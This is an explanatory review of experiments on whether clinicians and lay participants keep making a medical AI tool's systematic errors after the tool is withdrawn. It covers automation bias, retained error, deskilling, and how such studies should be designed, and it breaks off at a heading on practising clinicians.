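# Do clinicians keep making an AI tool's errors after the tool is withdrawn?

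## What it means for an AI tool's errors to outlast the tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in medicine analyze a scan, a tissue slide or a patient's record and suggest an answer, which a clinician decides whether to accept. Some tools make consistent errors. Suppose a hospital uses one to help read mammograms, the X-ray images on which radiologists look for breast cancer. The tool does well overall, but it marks calcium in the walls of the breast's arteries, a common and harmless finding, as suspicious. Radiologists who used to ignore this pattern start calling women back for more tests because of it. A year later the hospital switches the tool off, but some of them keep calling women back for calcified arteries.

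That case is invented, but *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports a similar experiment, with a fictitious disease and an AI that was wrong on every image of one kind. A systematic error is one that a tool makes repeatedly on one kind of case. It amounts to a rule, such as "calcified arteries are suspicious", that people can learn. Users can learn little from scattered mistakes, except perhaps to think less of the tool.

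### How the error gets in

A tool's errors can outlast it only if they first enter clinicians' decisions, usually through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong and evidence against it is available. Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on a wrong prompt, as with the calcified arteries. If they miss something because the tool didn't prompt them, the error is one of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer that the tool left unmarked.

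Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's drug list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the alert software caught the dangerous drug, missed it and warned against a safe one instead, or was off. With the software off, students prescribed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and faulty software raised it to 77.8%. The false warnings had a larger effect. Students who saw them left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, against 7.4% with no software. Students could open a drug reference at any point, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

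Students missed about half of the dangerous drugs without any software, so the faulty alerts account for 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% they missed with it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* makes the same kind of comparison, in an experiment where people dealt with identical events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. On the events where the aid did not fail, people did modestly better with it.

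*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference in radiology, though it is now dated. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide on the next step. A purported AI suggested a category for each image. It was right on all of the first ten, a training set, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

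| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which is the commission error of the opening case. Experience helped, but not nearly enough. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study. They still got only 45.5% of the wrongly advised cases right, though this figure is rough because there were only five of them. The larger problem is that nobody in the experiment read without the AI. Some of the gap between 80% and 20%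 comes from the help that readers got from correct suggestions, and the experiment provides no way to tell how much.

A 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues did include unaided reading. They published it in *European Radiology* as *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI, then with the AI plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing the areas that most influenced its output. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, a change small enough to be plausible, and did not tell the radiologists.

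Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct first reading for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Committing to an answer first therefore protected them very little, although Pesapane and colleagues propose an initial unaided read as one safeguard. Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but the heatmap reading came last, so familiarity with the cases may explain some of the drop. Because half of the examinations showed cancer and the AI erred far more often than a tool in real use, the researchers present the result as showing the direction of the effect, not how often it happens in screening.

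Both experiments used errors that researchers had planted. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, instead used the real mistakes of a commercial product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme in Britain read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with the AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, a large omission effect for people with a median of 14 years' experience. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so there was no sign of a commission effect. The unaided readers had already called most of these cases suspicious, which left little room for false prompts to lower that share. Still, for experienced mammogram readers, the evidence of omission errors is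 clearer than the evidence of commission errors, such as the one with calcified arteries.

None of this evidence directly shows what happens after the advice stops. In the 2023 experiment, participants had the advice until the end, and in the two 2026 studies, they read unaided before reading with the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

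### What can follow withdrawal

Withdrawal here means that a tool stops advising clinicians, whether because it is switched off, recalled, replaced or down. Several different things can happen afterwards, and a hospital cannot tell them apart by looking only at overall accuracy.

Retained error is error of the tool's kind that its former users make without it, beyond the rate among people who never used it. If former users of the mammography tool call calcified arteries suspicious more often than radiologists who never had it, the excess is retained error. The comparison is needed because radiologists with no tool also sometimes call harmless calcium suspicious. The definition covers omissions too. If the tool always missed one kind of cancer, its former users might keep missing it.

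Suppose the former users also become wary of other harmless calcium, such as deposits in the skin. This would be generalisation, the spread of a retained error to similar cases on which the tool never gave advice. It is harder to find because checking for the tool's known mistakes would not reveal it.

Deskilling is a general loss of unaided ability after relying on a tool, and it need not follow the tool's own errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, gives the example of a radiologist who slowly loses confidence or proficiency in reading without algorithmic input. Such a radiologist would get worse at cases the tool had always handled well. The usual figures for deskilling come from colonoscopy, where, as Sánchez recounts, doctors' unassisted detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine AI use. A clinician could lose unaided ability, retain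 the tool's errors, or do both.

Clinicians may also find less after a tool is withdrawn because they have lost its help, even if their own skill is unchanged. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, also in Sánchez's review, doctors working with AI found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients, against 40.4% for doctors working without it. If the AI were withdrawn, one would expect the detection rate to fall by about 14 percentage points with no change in the doctors' skill.

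### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. If people perform worse after losing a useful resource, that alone is not evidence that using it harmed them. The paper adds that comparing people with their earlier selves is not enough, because they would have changed anyway through practice and the passage of time. The right comparison is with how they would be now if they had taken a different path.

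In a hypothetical example, radiologists at the hospital call calcified arteries suspicious in 10% of cases before the tool arrives, 45% while they use it, and 20% six months after it is switched off.

Anyone watching for a fall in accuracy would see nothing wrong here, since accuracy on these images has gone *up* since the switch-off. Someone who digs out the old records would see 20% against the original 10% and conclude that 10 points of error had stuck. That could be wrong in either direction:

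- A well-publicised missed cancer has made radiologists everywhere more cautious. At a similar hospital that never had the tool, the rate has gone from 10% to 18%. The retained error is 2 points.
- Radiologists elsewhere have been getting better at recognising the pattern, and at the similar hospital the rate is down to 5%. The retained error is 15 points.

The former users' figures are the same in both versions, and only the other hospital's figures differ. Any test for retained error therefore needs a never-exposed group, meaning people who did the same work over the same period without the AI. It also needs an unaided phase, in which everyone decides without the AI. Finally, it needs to score the cases the tool got wrong separately, because errors on one uncommon pattern can easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of images.

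The never-exposed group has to be comparable to the group that used the tool. Experimenters can achieve this by randomly assigning people to use the tool or not. Hospitals usually can't, and departments that buy an AI tool may well differ from those that don't in their patients or their staff's training. Any difference between the two groups might therefore have existed before the tool was installed.

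### How tools leave use, and what users learn

A radiologist who knows that the tool was wrong about calcified arteries has a reason to drop a habit learned from it, but not one who knows only that the tool is gone. Tools go out of use in at least five ways, and clinicians normally learn of the error only when there is a recall.

In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a faulty device or removes it from the market, and tells its customers why. But the customer is the hospital, and the notice is mainly about what to do with the product. The hospital decides whether every radiologist who worked with the tool hears which pattern it got wrong, and in which direction. Telling them could also lead to new errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which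 people reject what a machine offers. Radiologists who learn that they were misled about calcium might overcorrect and pass over calcium that deserves a second look.

When a hospital replaces a tool with one it prefers, staff hear about the new product, and nobody may ever have established that the old one made any particular error. The clinicians also never work without a tool, so an error they retained from the old one would show up, if at all, as disagreement with the new one. A good new tool may correct the error before anyone notices it.

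A software update is even easier to miss because the product on the screen keeps the same name. Release notes may report better accuracy, but users can't learn from an overall figure which pattern the old version misread. If the update repairs a fault that regulators treat as grounds for a recall, however, the manufacturer has to send a notice.

A hospital's contract for an AI tool may end because of the price or because a pilot project ran out of money. Neither reason is related to the tool's errors or prompts anyone to mention them, and the hospital may not know about them.

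Finally, downtime is a temporary withdrawal, for maintenance or because a network has failed. Users learn that the tool is unavailable and perhaps when it will be back, but they learn nothing about the quality of its advice. Since they expect it back, they have no reason to rethink how they read images. Until then they read without it, using whatever habits they formed while it was running.

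## Experiments with members of the public

Vicente and Matute, psychologists at Deusto University in Bilbao, ran the first direct test of whether people keep making an AI's errors after it is withdrawn. Their participants were students and paid online volunteers. The disease, the tissue images and the AI were all invented, so participants could not bring medical knowledge or habits of reading images that might be confused with the AI's effect.

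### The tissue-image task

Each image was a square of 2,500 small cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, scattered at random. Participants decided whether the tissue showed a made-up disease, Lindsay Syndrome. The right answer was positive if most of the cells were dark and negative if most were light. Half of the participants learned the opposite rule, so that a preference for one colour couldn't explain the results. The description here follows the first rule.

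The ratio of dark to light in the images was 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 or 20/80. Images closer to an even split are harder, but people working alone rarely got them wrong. Everyone practised on 12 images first and had to get at least five of the last six right. The researchers excluded anyone who failed this twice.

The main phase had 60 images, ten of each mix. Participants with the AI saw its answer in a label above each image, either "positive" in orange or "negative" in blue. The AI was right on 50 images and wrong on the ten 40/60 images, which it called positive although most of the cells were light. The researchers kept the 40/60 images out of the first ten to let people build up some trust in the AI.

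Experiment 1 tested only whether the AI's error would affect people's decisions, and did not include a later phase without the AI. Of 169 psychology students, the 85 who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 images, compared with 0.69 for the 84 who did not.

### Switching the AI off

Experiment 2 added a never-exposed group. Vicente and Matute recruited 199 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and randomly gave the AI to 100 of them. The other 99 saw the same images in the same order but never had any advice. After the same 60 images, everyone classified 25 more with no AI.

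People with the AI got 35% of the 40/60 images wrong, and 18% after it was switched off. The group that never had the AI got 6% wrong in the first phase and 5% in the second. Switching the AI off therefore roughly halved the errors, but its former users still made them more than three times as often as people who had never had it.

These figures are enough to work out a retained share, which is the excess error rate after withdrawal divided by the excess error rate during use, each measured against people who never had the tool:

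(18 − 5) ÷ (35 − 6) = 13 ÷ 29, or about 45%.

The retained share depends on which part of the AI phase counts as "during use". People followed the wrong advice more as the phase went on, so the 35% averages a lower rate in the first half and a higher rate in the second. The retained share would be smaller if it were measured against the rate for the last images with the AI.

Former users did no worse than the never-exposed group on the other images. The best check is the 60/40 images, which are as close to an even split as the 40/60 ones but which the AI had labelled correctly. Former users got 2% of these wrong, and the never-exposed group got 3% wrong. If using the AI had made people careless or less able in general, they should have made more errors on these images too. Former users therefore seem to have kept making the AI's error without losing skill, at least on an easy task.

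Error rates also varied widely between people. In the unaided phase, former users' error rates averaged 18%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far individuals lie from the average) of 31 percentage points. Since nobody can score below zero, a spread that wide almost certainly means that many people never made the error and a minority made it often.

To test for generalisation, Vicente and Matute included five images with exactly equal numbers of dark and light cells among the last 25. The AI had never labelled such an image. Former users classified 58% of them in the direction of the AI's error, which is 8 points above chance and 15 points above the never-exposed group's 43%. The rule gives no answer for these images, so the classifications can't be errors, but they do show a lean in how people dealt with unclear cases.

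At the end, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes in its advice. Those who made more of its errors tended to rate it as more helpful and more accurate, so some of them presumably never realised they had errors to unlearn.

### The experiment in which errors hardly fell

In Experiment 3, 197 new volunteers each worked on 40 images with the AI and 40 without it. Ninety-eight had the AI first and 99 worked unaided first. Each phase contained ten 40/60 images, so the AI was now wrong on a quarter of the images it labelled. On-screen notices showed when the AI was on or off.

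Vicente and Matute expected that working unaided first would protect people from the bad advice. It didn't. The group that started alone got 7% of the 40/60 images wrong, and when the AI came on, that rose to 37%, the same rate as in the group that had the AI from the start. These people had just shown that they could do the task almost perfectly, and many of them still deferred to the label. (This safeguard differs from the one that Pesapane and colleagues tried with radiologists, who committed to an answer on each case before seeing the advice on that same case.)

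Only the group that had the AI first went on to work without it. That group's error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards. On the evenly split images, its members chose the answer the AI favored 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used the AI. Of all participants, 80.7% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

Nearly all of the error seems to have persisted after the AI tool was withdrawn, and Vicente and Matute stress that the decrease was not statistically significant. But this interpretation has two problems.

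The second phase had no never-exposed group, because everyone else had the AI on by the time the AI-first group was working alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference between people who have lost an AI's advice and people who never had it the skilling effect. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

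Unlike Experiment 2, Experiment 3 could not make that comparison. The nearest substitute is the other group's 7% error rate when working alone, but that group was fresh, whereas the AI-first group had already worked through 40 images. Tiredness might have raised the AI-first group's error rate, or practice might have lowered it. Neither seems to have mattered much in Experiment 2, where the never-exposed group's error rate went from 6% to 5%. So most of the 33% is probably retained error, but the experiment can't show exactly how much.

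The other problem is the statistical test, which compared the last five 40/60 images with the AI to the first five without it and gave a p-value of .085. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and by convention researchers call a result significant when it is below .05. Missing that threshold doesn't show that nothing changed. As Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, researchers need a separate test to claim there is no difference. They must specify the largest difference that would count as none, then show that the real one is smaller.

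Here the evidence favours a fall in errors. The test statistic was 2.86, which on its own would give a p-value of about .005, but Vicente and Matute corrected for multiple comparisons, which raised it to .085. The correction is a sensible precaution against false positives, but it makes real changes easier to miss. Errors had again risen during the AI phase, so the drop when the AI was switched off was probably larger than the change from 37% to 33% suggests.

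### Later repeats of the task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three more experiments with the same task. They mainly tested warnings, but each included a group that had the AI but got no warning, and these groups serve as replications. In the second and third experiments, the AI was wrong on the 60/40 images instead of the 40/60 ones. The second also has separate results for an AI that called healthy tissue diseased (false positives) and one that called diseased tissue healthy (false negatives).

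The table gives error rates on the images the AI got wrong, for these groups and for the two 2023 experiments that had an unaided phase.

| Experiment | People who had the AI | With the AI | After it | Never-exposed group, same two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 100 | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 98 | 37% | 33% | None in the second phase |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | 59 | 29% | 19% | None |
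| 2026, Experiment 2, false positives | 49 | 35% | 31% | None |
| 2026, Experiment 2, false negatives | 49 | 24% | 24% | None |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | 84 | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% |

The last row is the most useful because Vicente and Matute registered the plan in advance and included 78 people who never had the AI. The excess error was 31 points during use and 18 afterwards, a retained share of about 58%. The never-exposed group had read a warning about AI errors, but this can hardly have mattered because they had no AI advice to follow. Former users also leaned the AI's way on evenly split images more than the never-exposed group did. The central result of 2023 therefore held up, with a similar retained share.

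The results are much less consistent on how far errors fall when the AI is switched off. Errors fell by roughly 30% to 50% in three of the six groups and barely changed in the other three. No obvious difference in the experiments explains this. For example, participants saw on-screen notices that the AI was off both in the 2023 experiment where errors hardly fell and in the 2026 one where they fell by about 30%. Some of the variation may be chance, because the groups were small (49 to 100 people) and the people in them differed so much from one another.

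The rows without a never-exposed group need caution because it is unclear how many errors people would have made working alone. In 2023 they got about 5% wrong, but in the last experiment the never-exposed group got 13% of the 40/60 images wrong, perhaps because dark cells stand out and look more numerous than they are. The first experiment of 2026 also used 40/60 images, so the 19% left over there could include about 6 to 14 points of retained error, depending on which baseline is subtracted.

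In the same comparison, people who had used the AI did better on the 40/60 images, which it now labelled correctly. They got only 6% wrong in the unaided phase, less than half the rate of people who never had the AI. The paper doesn't test this difference, but the result suggests that people can keep good habits from a tool along with the bad one.

In the second and third of the 2026 experiments, more than 80% of unwarned users reported mistakes in the AI's advice. Unwarned users estimated, on average, that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time in the first experiment and 19% in the third, compared with a true rate of 16.7%. People can evidently judge how often a tool errs without working out which cases it gets wrong, but only knowing which cases would help them stop making the error later.

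The same two researchers ran all of these replications, using the same kind of images and the same sort of invented AI. The replications make it unlikely that the first result was due to chance, but any peculiarity of the task would affect all of them.

### How far the tissue results reach

Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments show that people kept making the AI's error for minutes after it was switched off, but not whether they would still make it the next day. The unaided phase started as soon as the AI phase ended, and people took about 14 minutes on average to complete the near-identical online version of 2026, including the instructions and practice. The experiments therefore don't support the 2023 paper's statement that biased advice can influence people "in the long term".

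In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, two outside experts questioned how far the study applies to medicine. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, called the design "almost flawless" as psychology but saw very limited implications for physicians and their tools, because the study tested neither. Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, agreed and said the premise didn't match medical imaging.

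Kvedar and Dreyer are right that the percentages can't be applied to hospitals, but it is hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. Participants had learned the rule only a few minutes earlier, so when the AI was withdrawn they couldn't rely on years of practice, as a radiologist would. That could make the retained error larger in the experiments than in care. But participants could check every label by looking at the image, whereas a clinician reading an ambiguous scan often can't tell that the advice is wrong. Clinicians may also use a tool for months rather than minutes, which gives them far more time to absorb its errors.

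The ease of the task also makes the result more striking, because people kept making an error they could recognize, on images that others classified almost perfectly. Vicente et al. (2025) examined whether medical training changes this in a study of 86 medical students.

### Biased AI in other tasks

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people learn an AI's bias in non-medical tasks. Their work, at University College London, involved 1,401 people. Most of it measured people's own judgement while the AI was still in use, so it is stronger evidence that people pick up an AI's bias than that they keep it after the AI is withdrawn.

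In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked, on average, more sad or more happy. The right answer was "more sad" half the time, but earlier volunteers had chosen it 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on those volunteers' answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

Fifty new people then judged 300 sets of faces alongside this program. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's and could then change their own. The first answer matters most here because they could not have copied it from the screen. These people said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before using the program, 50.7% in the first of six blocks with it and 61.4% in the last. Another 50 people, who saw other volunteers' answers instead of the program's, showed no such increase.

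Part of this drift came from people's belief that the advice was from an AI. When Glickman and Sharot presented the program's answers as another person's, the drift was smaller, reaching 55.3% in the last block. People also changed their answers more often when an AI disagreed with them (33% of cases) than when a human partner did (11%).

But the experiment had no phase without the AI, so it can't rule out that people were trying to match an answer they knew was coming and would have stopped as soon as the AI was gone.

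In a second task, people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage was moving to the right. Again they gave their own estimate first, and 120 people worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 displays each. One was always accurate, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made errors that were just as large but scattered in both directions. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 before they had used any algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, for 150 displays. Their bias grew from block to block and reached 5 points, still only a fifth of the algorithm's own bias. The scattered errors produced no detectable bias, which fits the idea that people learn a tool's error when it follows a pattern.

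Accurate advice also had a lasting influence within the session. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equally large effects.

The order of the algorithms also gives a rough indication of what happens when one tool replaces another. By design, about two thirds of the participants used the scattered algorithm directly after the biased one. With the scattered algorithm, people's estimates were on average only 1.2 points too high, which was not distinguishable from their starting level, so there is no sign of much carry-over. This evidence is weak because the average includes people who had not yet used the biased algorithm, and because the new algorithm showed its answer after every estimate and could have corrected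 them. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a replacement without the old tool's bias helps to remove the error.

Only the third experiment by Glickman and Sharot measured judgement after the AI material was removed. It used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that generates images from written descriptions. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, the program produced white men 85% of the time, well above their real share of financial managers. One hundred participants first looked at 100 line-ups of six people and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Each line-up had a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Half the participants then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the other half viewed abstract patterns. Afterwards, everyone did the line-ups again.

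Participants who saw the AI's pictures picked a white man 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. In the comparison group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points, and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result. The experiment used a real AI product and had a proper comparison group that was never exposed to its pictures. Unlike clinicians receiving AI advice, however, the participants only looked at pictures and never got a recommendation on a case. The line-ups also had no right answer against which to measure errors. The second measurement here also came in the same session as the exposure, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect lasts.

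## Experiments with medical students and physicians

Medical training could protect people from an AI's errors by making them more careful with anything that looks like a diagnosis and by giving them knowledge to check the advice against. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested the effect of greater care by giving the tissue-image task to 86 first- and third-year medical students, whose average age was about 20. The disease was still invented, so their medical knowledge could not help them, but they might have felt more responsible for getting a diagnosis right and relied less on the AI.

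The researchers randomly assigned 43 of the students to use the AI. As before, it was wrong on ten of the 60 images, the 40/60 ones. Everyone then classified 25 images without it. The researchers didn't tell the students how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

| Images | Students who had the AI | Never-exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 40/60, errors with the AI on | 35% | 1% |
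| 40/60, errors after it was off | 26% | 1% |
| All others, errors with the AI on | 0% | 1% |
| All others, errors after it was off | 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split, classified the AI's way after it was off | 76% | 39% |

With the AI on, the students had a 35% error rate, the same as the online volunteers in the comparable 2023 experiment. The retained share is (26 − 1) ÷ (35 − 1), or about 74%, compared with 45% and 58% in the two experiments on the public that allow the calculation. This doesn't show that medical students are more likely to keep making the errors, because each student saw only five 40/60 images in the unaided phase. If students varied as much as the volunteers did, chance alone could move their 26% unaided error rate by about nine points either way.

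The error also generalised to the evenly split images, where the gap between the groups was 37 points, more than twice the 15-point gap in the 2023 experiment.

Students who made the error more often after the AI was turned off tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match). Students who had used the faulty AI were no warier of AI advice in healthcare than those who had never been exposed to it. If a hospital asked its staff whether a withdrawn tool had misled them, those it had misled most would probably be the least likely to say so.

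### How one tool can leave a benefit and a harm

On the images that the AI had labelled correctly, its former users made almost no errors, while the group that had never used it made a few. The AI had labelled 50 images correctly and ten incorrectly, and students could learn from both kinds of label without knowing which were correct. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could produce both results, because a student who now needs fewer dark cells to call tissue diseased will misclassify 40/60 images but be surer of 60/40 ones.

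Whether former users make more or fewer errors overall than people who never used the tool depends on how common the misadvised pattern is. Their error rate was 25 percentage points higher on that pattern and about 2 points lower on everything else. The two effects cancel out when the pattern makes up about 7% of cases. In the unaided phase it made up a quarter of the images that had a right answer, so former users did worse overall. In a hospital where it made up 2% of cases, the same people would be slightly more accurate than colleagues who had never used the tool, and measuring only overall accuracy would make the tool's lasting effect look beneficial.

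### What survives the statistical criticism

In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues criticised how Vicente and colleagues had tested these differences. The tests treated every answer as independent, but each student gave several. A student who has picked up the AI's rule will probably get several of the five 40/60 images wrong, so the fifth error adds little evidence. Counting the 215 answers in each group as if they came from 215 people makes the results look more certain than they are. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore use the published rates only to describe what happened.

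The finding of harm holds up against this criticism. In the worst case, each student would get either all five images wrong or none. The 26% would then mean that about 11 of the 43 former users got all five wrong, compared with at most one of the 43 other students. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, still gives a p-value of about .003. For the evenly split images, the same worst case would be about 33 students against 17, a difference that is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

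The evidence for the benefit is much weaker. The never-exposed group made about 13 errors in 645 answers (2%), and two or three inattentive students could have made nearly all of them. The published p-value was .012, so accounting for even slight clustering of errors within students would raise it above .05. A similar benefit appeared in one of the experiments on the public but not in another.

The criticism also doesn't resolve the task's limits. The unaided phase again directly followed the AI phase, and Vicente and colleagues call for tests with more realistic images and a longer break between phases.

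### Physicians who could see that the AI was wrong

The students never found out which of their answers were wrong. Doctors sometimes do, because patients recover or come back, and this feedback might correct what a faulty tool has taught them. Cabitza and Vicente tested direct feedback on 289 medical students. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied how well doctors learn from patients' outcomes in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians had an average of 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

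Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group of patients, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

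| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the AI's labels and kept doing so over 60 outcomes. When the drug was effective, their own choices helped to hide the error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who looked only at who recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. Comparing treated patients across the two labels would have exposed the error, because they did equally well under both.

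That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because 70% of patients recovered under either label, yet physicians rated the drug 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They had little evidence of how those patients fared without the drug, since on average they left only six or seven untreated. They left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, which was enough to see that most recovered without it.

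Vinas and colleagues fairly point out that the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the AI was unproven, and were trained to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label may therefore have been sensible at the start. The physicians' final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen all the evidence they needed. The study also relied on what participants told the recruitment website to identify them as physicians.

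The AI was never withdrawn in this study, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether its errors persist afterward. Its label appeared with all 60 patients, and even the final questions used its two categories. The error could hardly have persisted in this task, because the patients had no symptoms or history, and without the labels a physician couldn't have told the two kinds of patient apart. A belief that the useless drug worked could have persisted, but the study didn't test this. The study does show that experience does little to correct errors while a tool is in use, even when outcomes are immediate and complete. Hospital outcomes are usually delayed and incomplete. If a radiologist calls a woman back over harmless calcium and the further tests are clear, the recall can look like caution rather than a mistake.

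### Beginners reading real scans

Testing the second kind of protection, medical knowledge, requires real cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, all new to diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. In one experiment, 80 trainees read 15 scans with a real AI's help and then 15 more alone. They got 87.7% of the later scans right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI.

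This is the strongest evidence that people can be better off after a tool is withdrawn than if they had never used it, and it is compatible with the tissue-image results. He and colleagues did not test whether trainees repeated the AI's own mistakes, and an overall gain of ten points could hide a loss on one uncommon kind of scan. The AI was wrong on only five of the 30 scans, and nothing suggests those five shared a pattern trainees could have learned. Trainees also accepted few of the AI's errors. During the assisted phase, they rejected its answer 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. They knew the AI was fallible, and the best performers won money.

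Two other results bear more directly on whether trainees retained the AI's errors. He and colleagues calculated how often trainees made mistakes on the same scans, as they would be expected to do if they had all absorbed the same error. Former AI users scored 42% lower than the never-exposed group. However, this score falls when people make fewer errors, and former users made about 45% fewer, so their remaining errors were about as concentrated on particular scans as the never-exposed group's.

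In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI only while diagnosing caught 8.3 percentage points fewer of the cancers than trainees with no AI, although their overall accuracy was higher. Trainees who had seen the AI only in a 25-minute workshop, and then diagnosed alone, caught 4.1 points fewer. That could be a habit carried over from the AI, but the margin of error runs from 9 points fewer to about 1 point more, so it includes no difference. In the experiment where trainees lost the AI halfway through, they caught 10.3 points more of the cancers than trainees who had never used it. Across these results, there is no consistent sign that using the AI left trainees prone to missing cancers.

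Working clinicians can also learn from good advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes clinicians who came to avoid common mistakes before the tool had warned them. This supports the idea that people apply what they learn from a tool to their own first decisions. The clinicians still had the tool, though, so the paper doesn't show whether the learning lasts without it.

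In these studies, any unaided phase came soon after the AI phase. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used a longer gap of 28 days between sessions. In it, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training looked for arthritis in 50 real knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without. Twenty-four of them used the AI first. The researchers found no detectable carry-over from one session to the next (p = .554).

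That result is weak evidence that retained errors fade within a month. The test measured accuracy on all 50 images together, including the 35 that the AI had got right according to the original labels. The AI's 15 mistakes were eight missed cases and seven false alarms, so users had no obvious rule to learn. The students also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. There were so few of them that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. It is also unclear which of the AI's answers were mistakes, because when Baltay and colleagues had a panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images again, the panel called 23 of the 50 indeterminate.

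### Practising clinicians reading real cases

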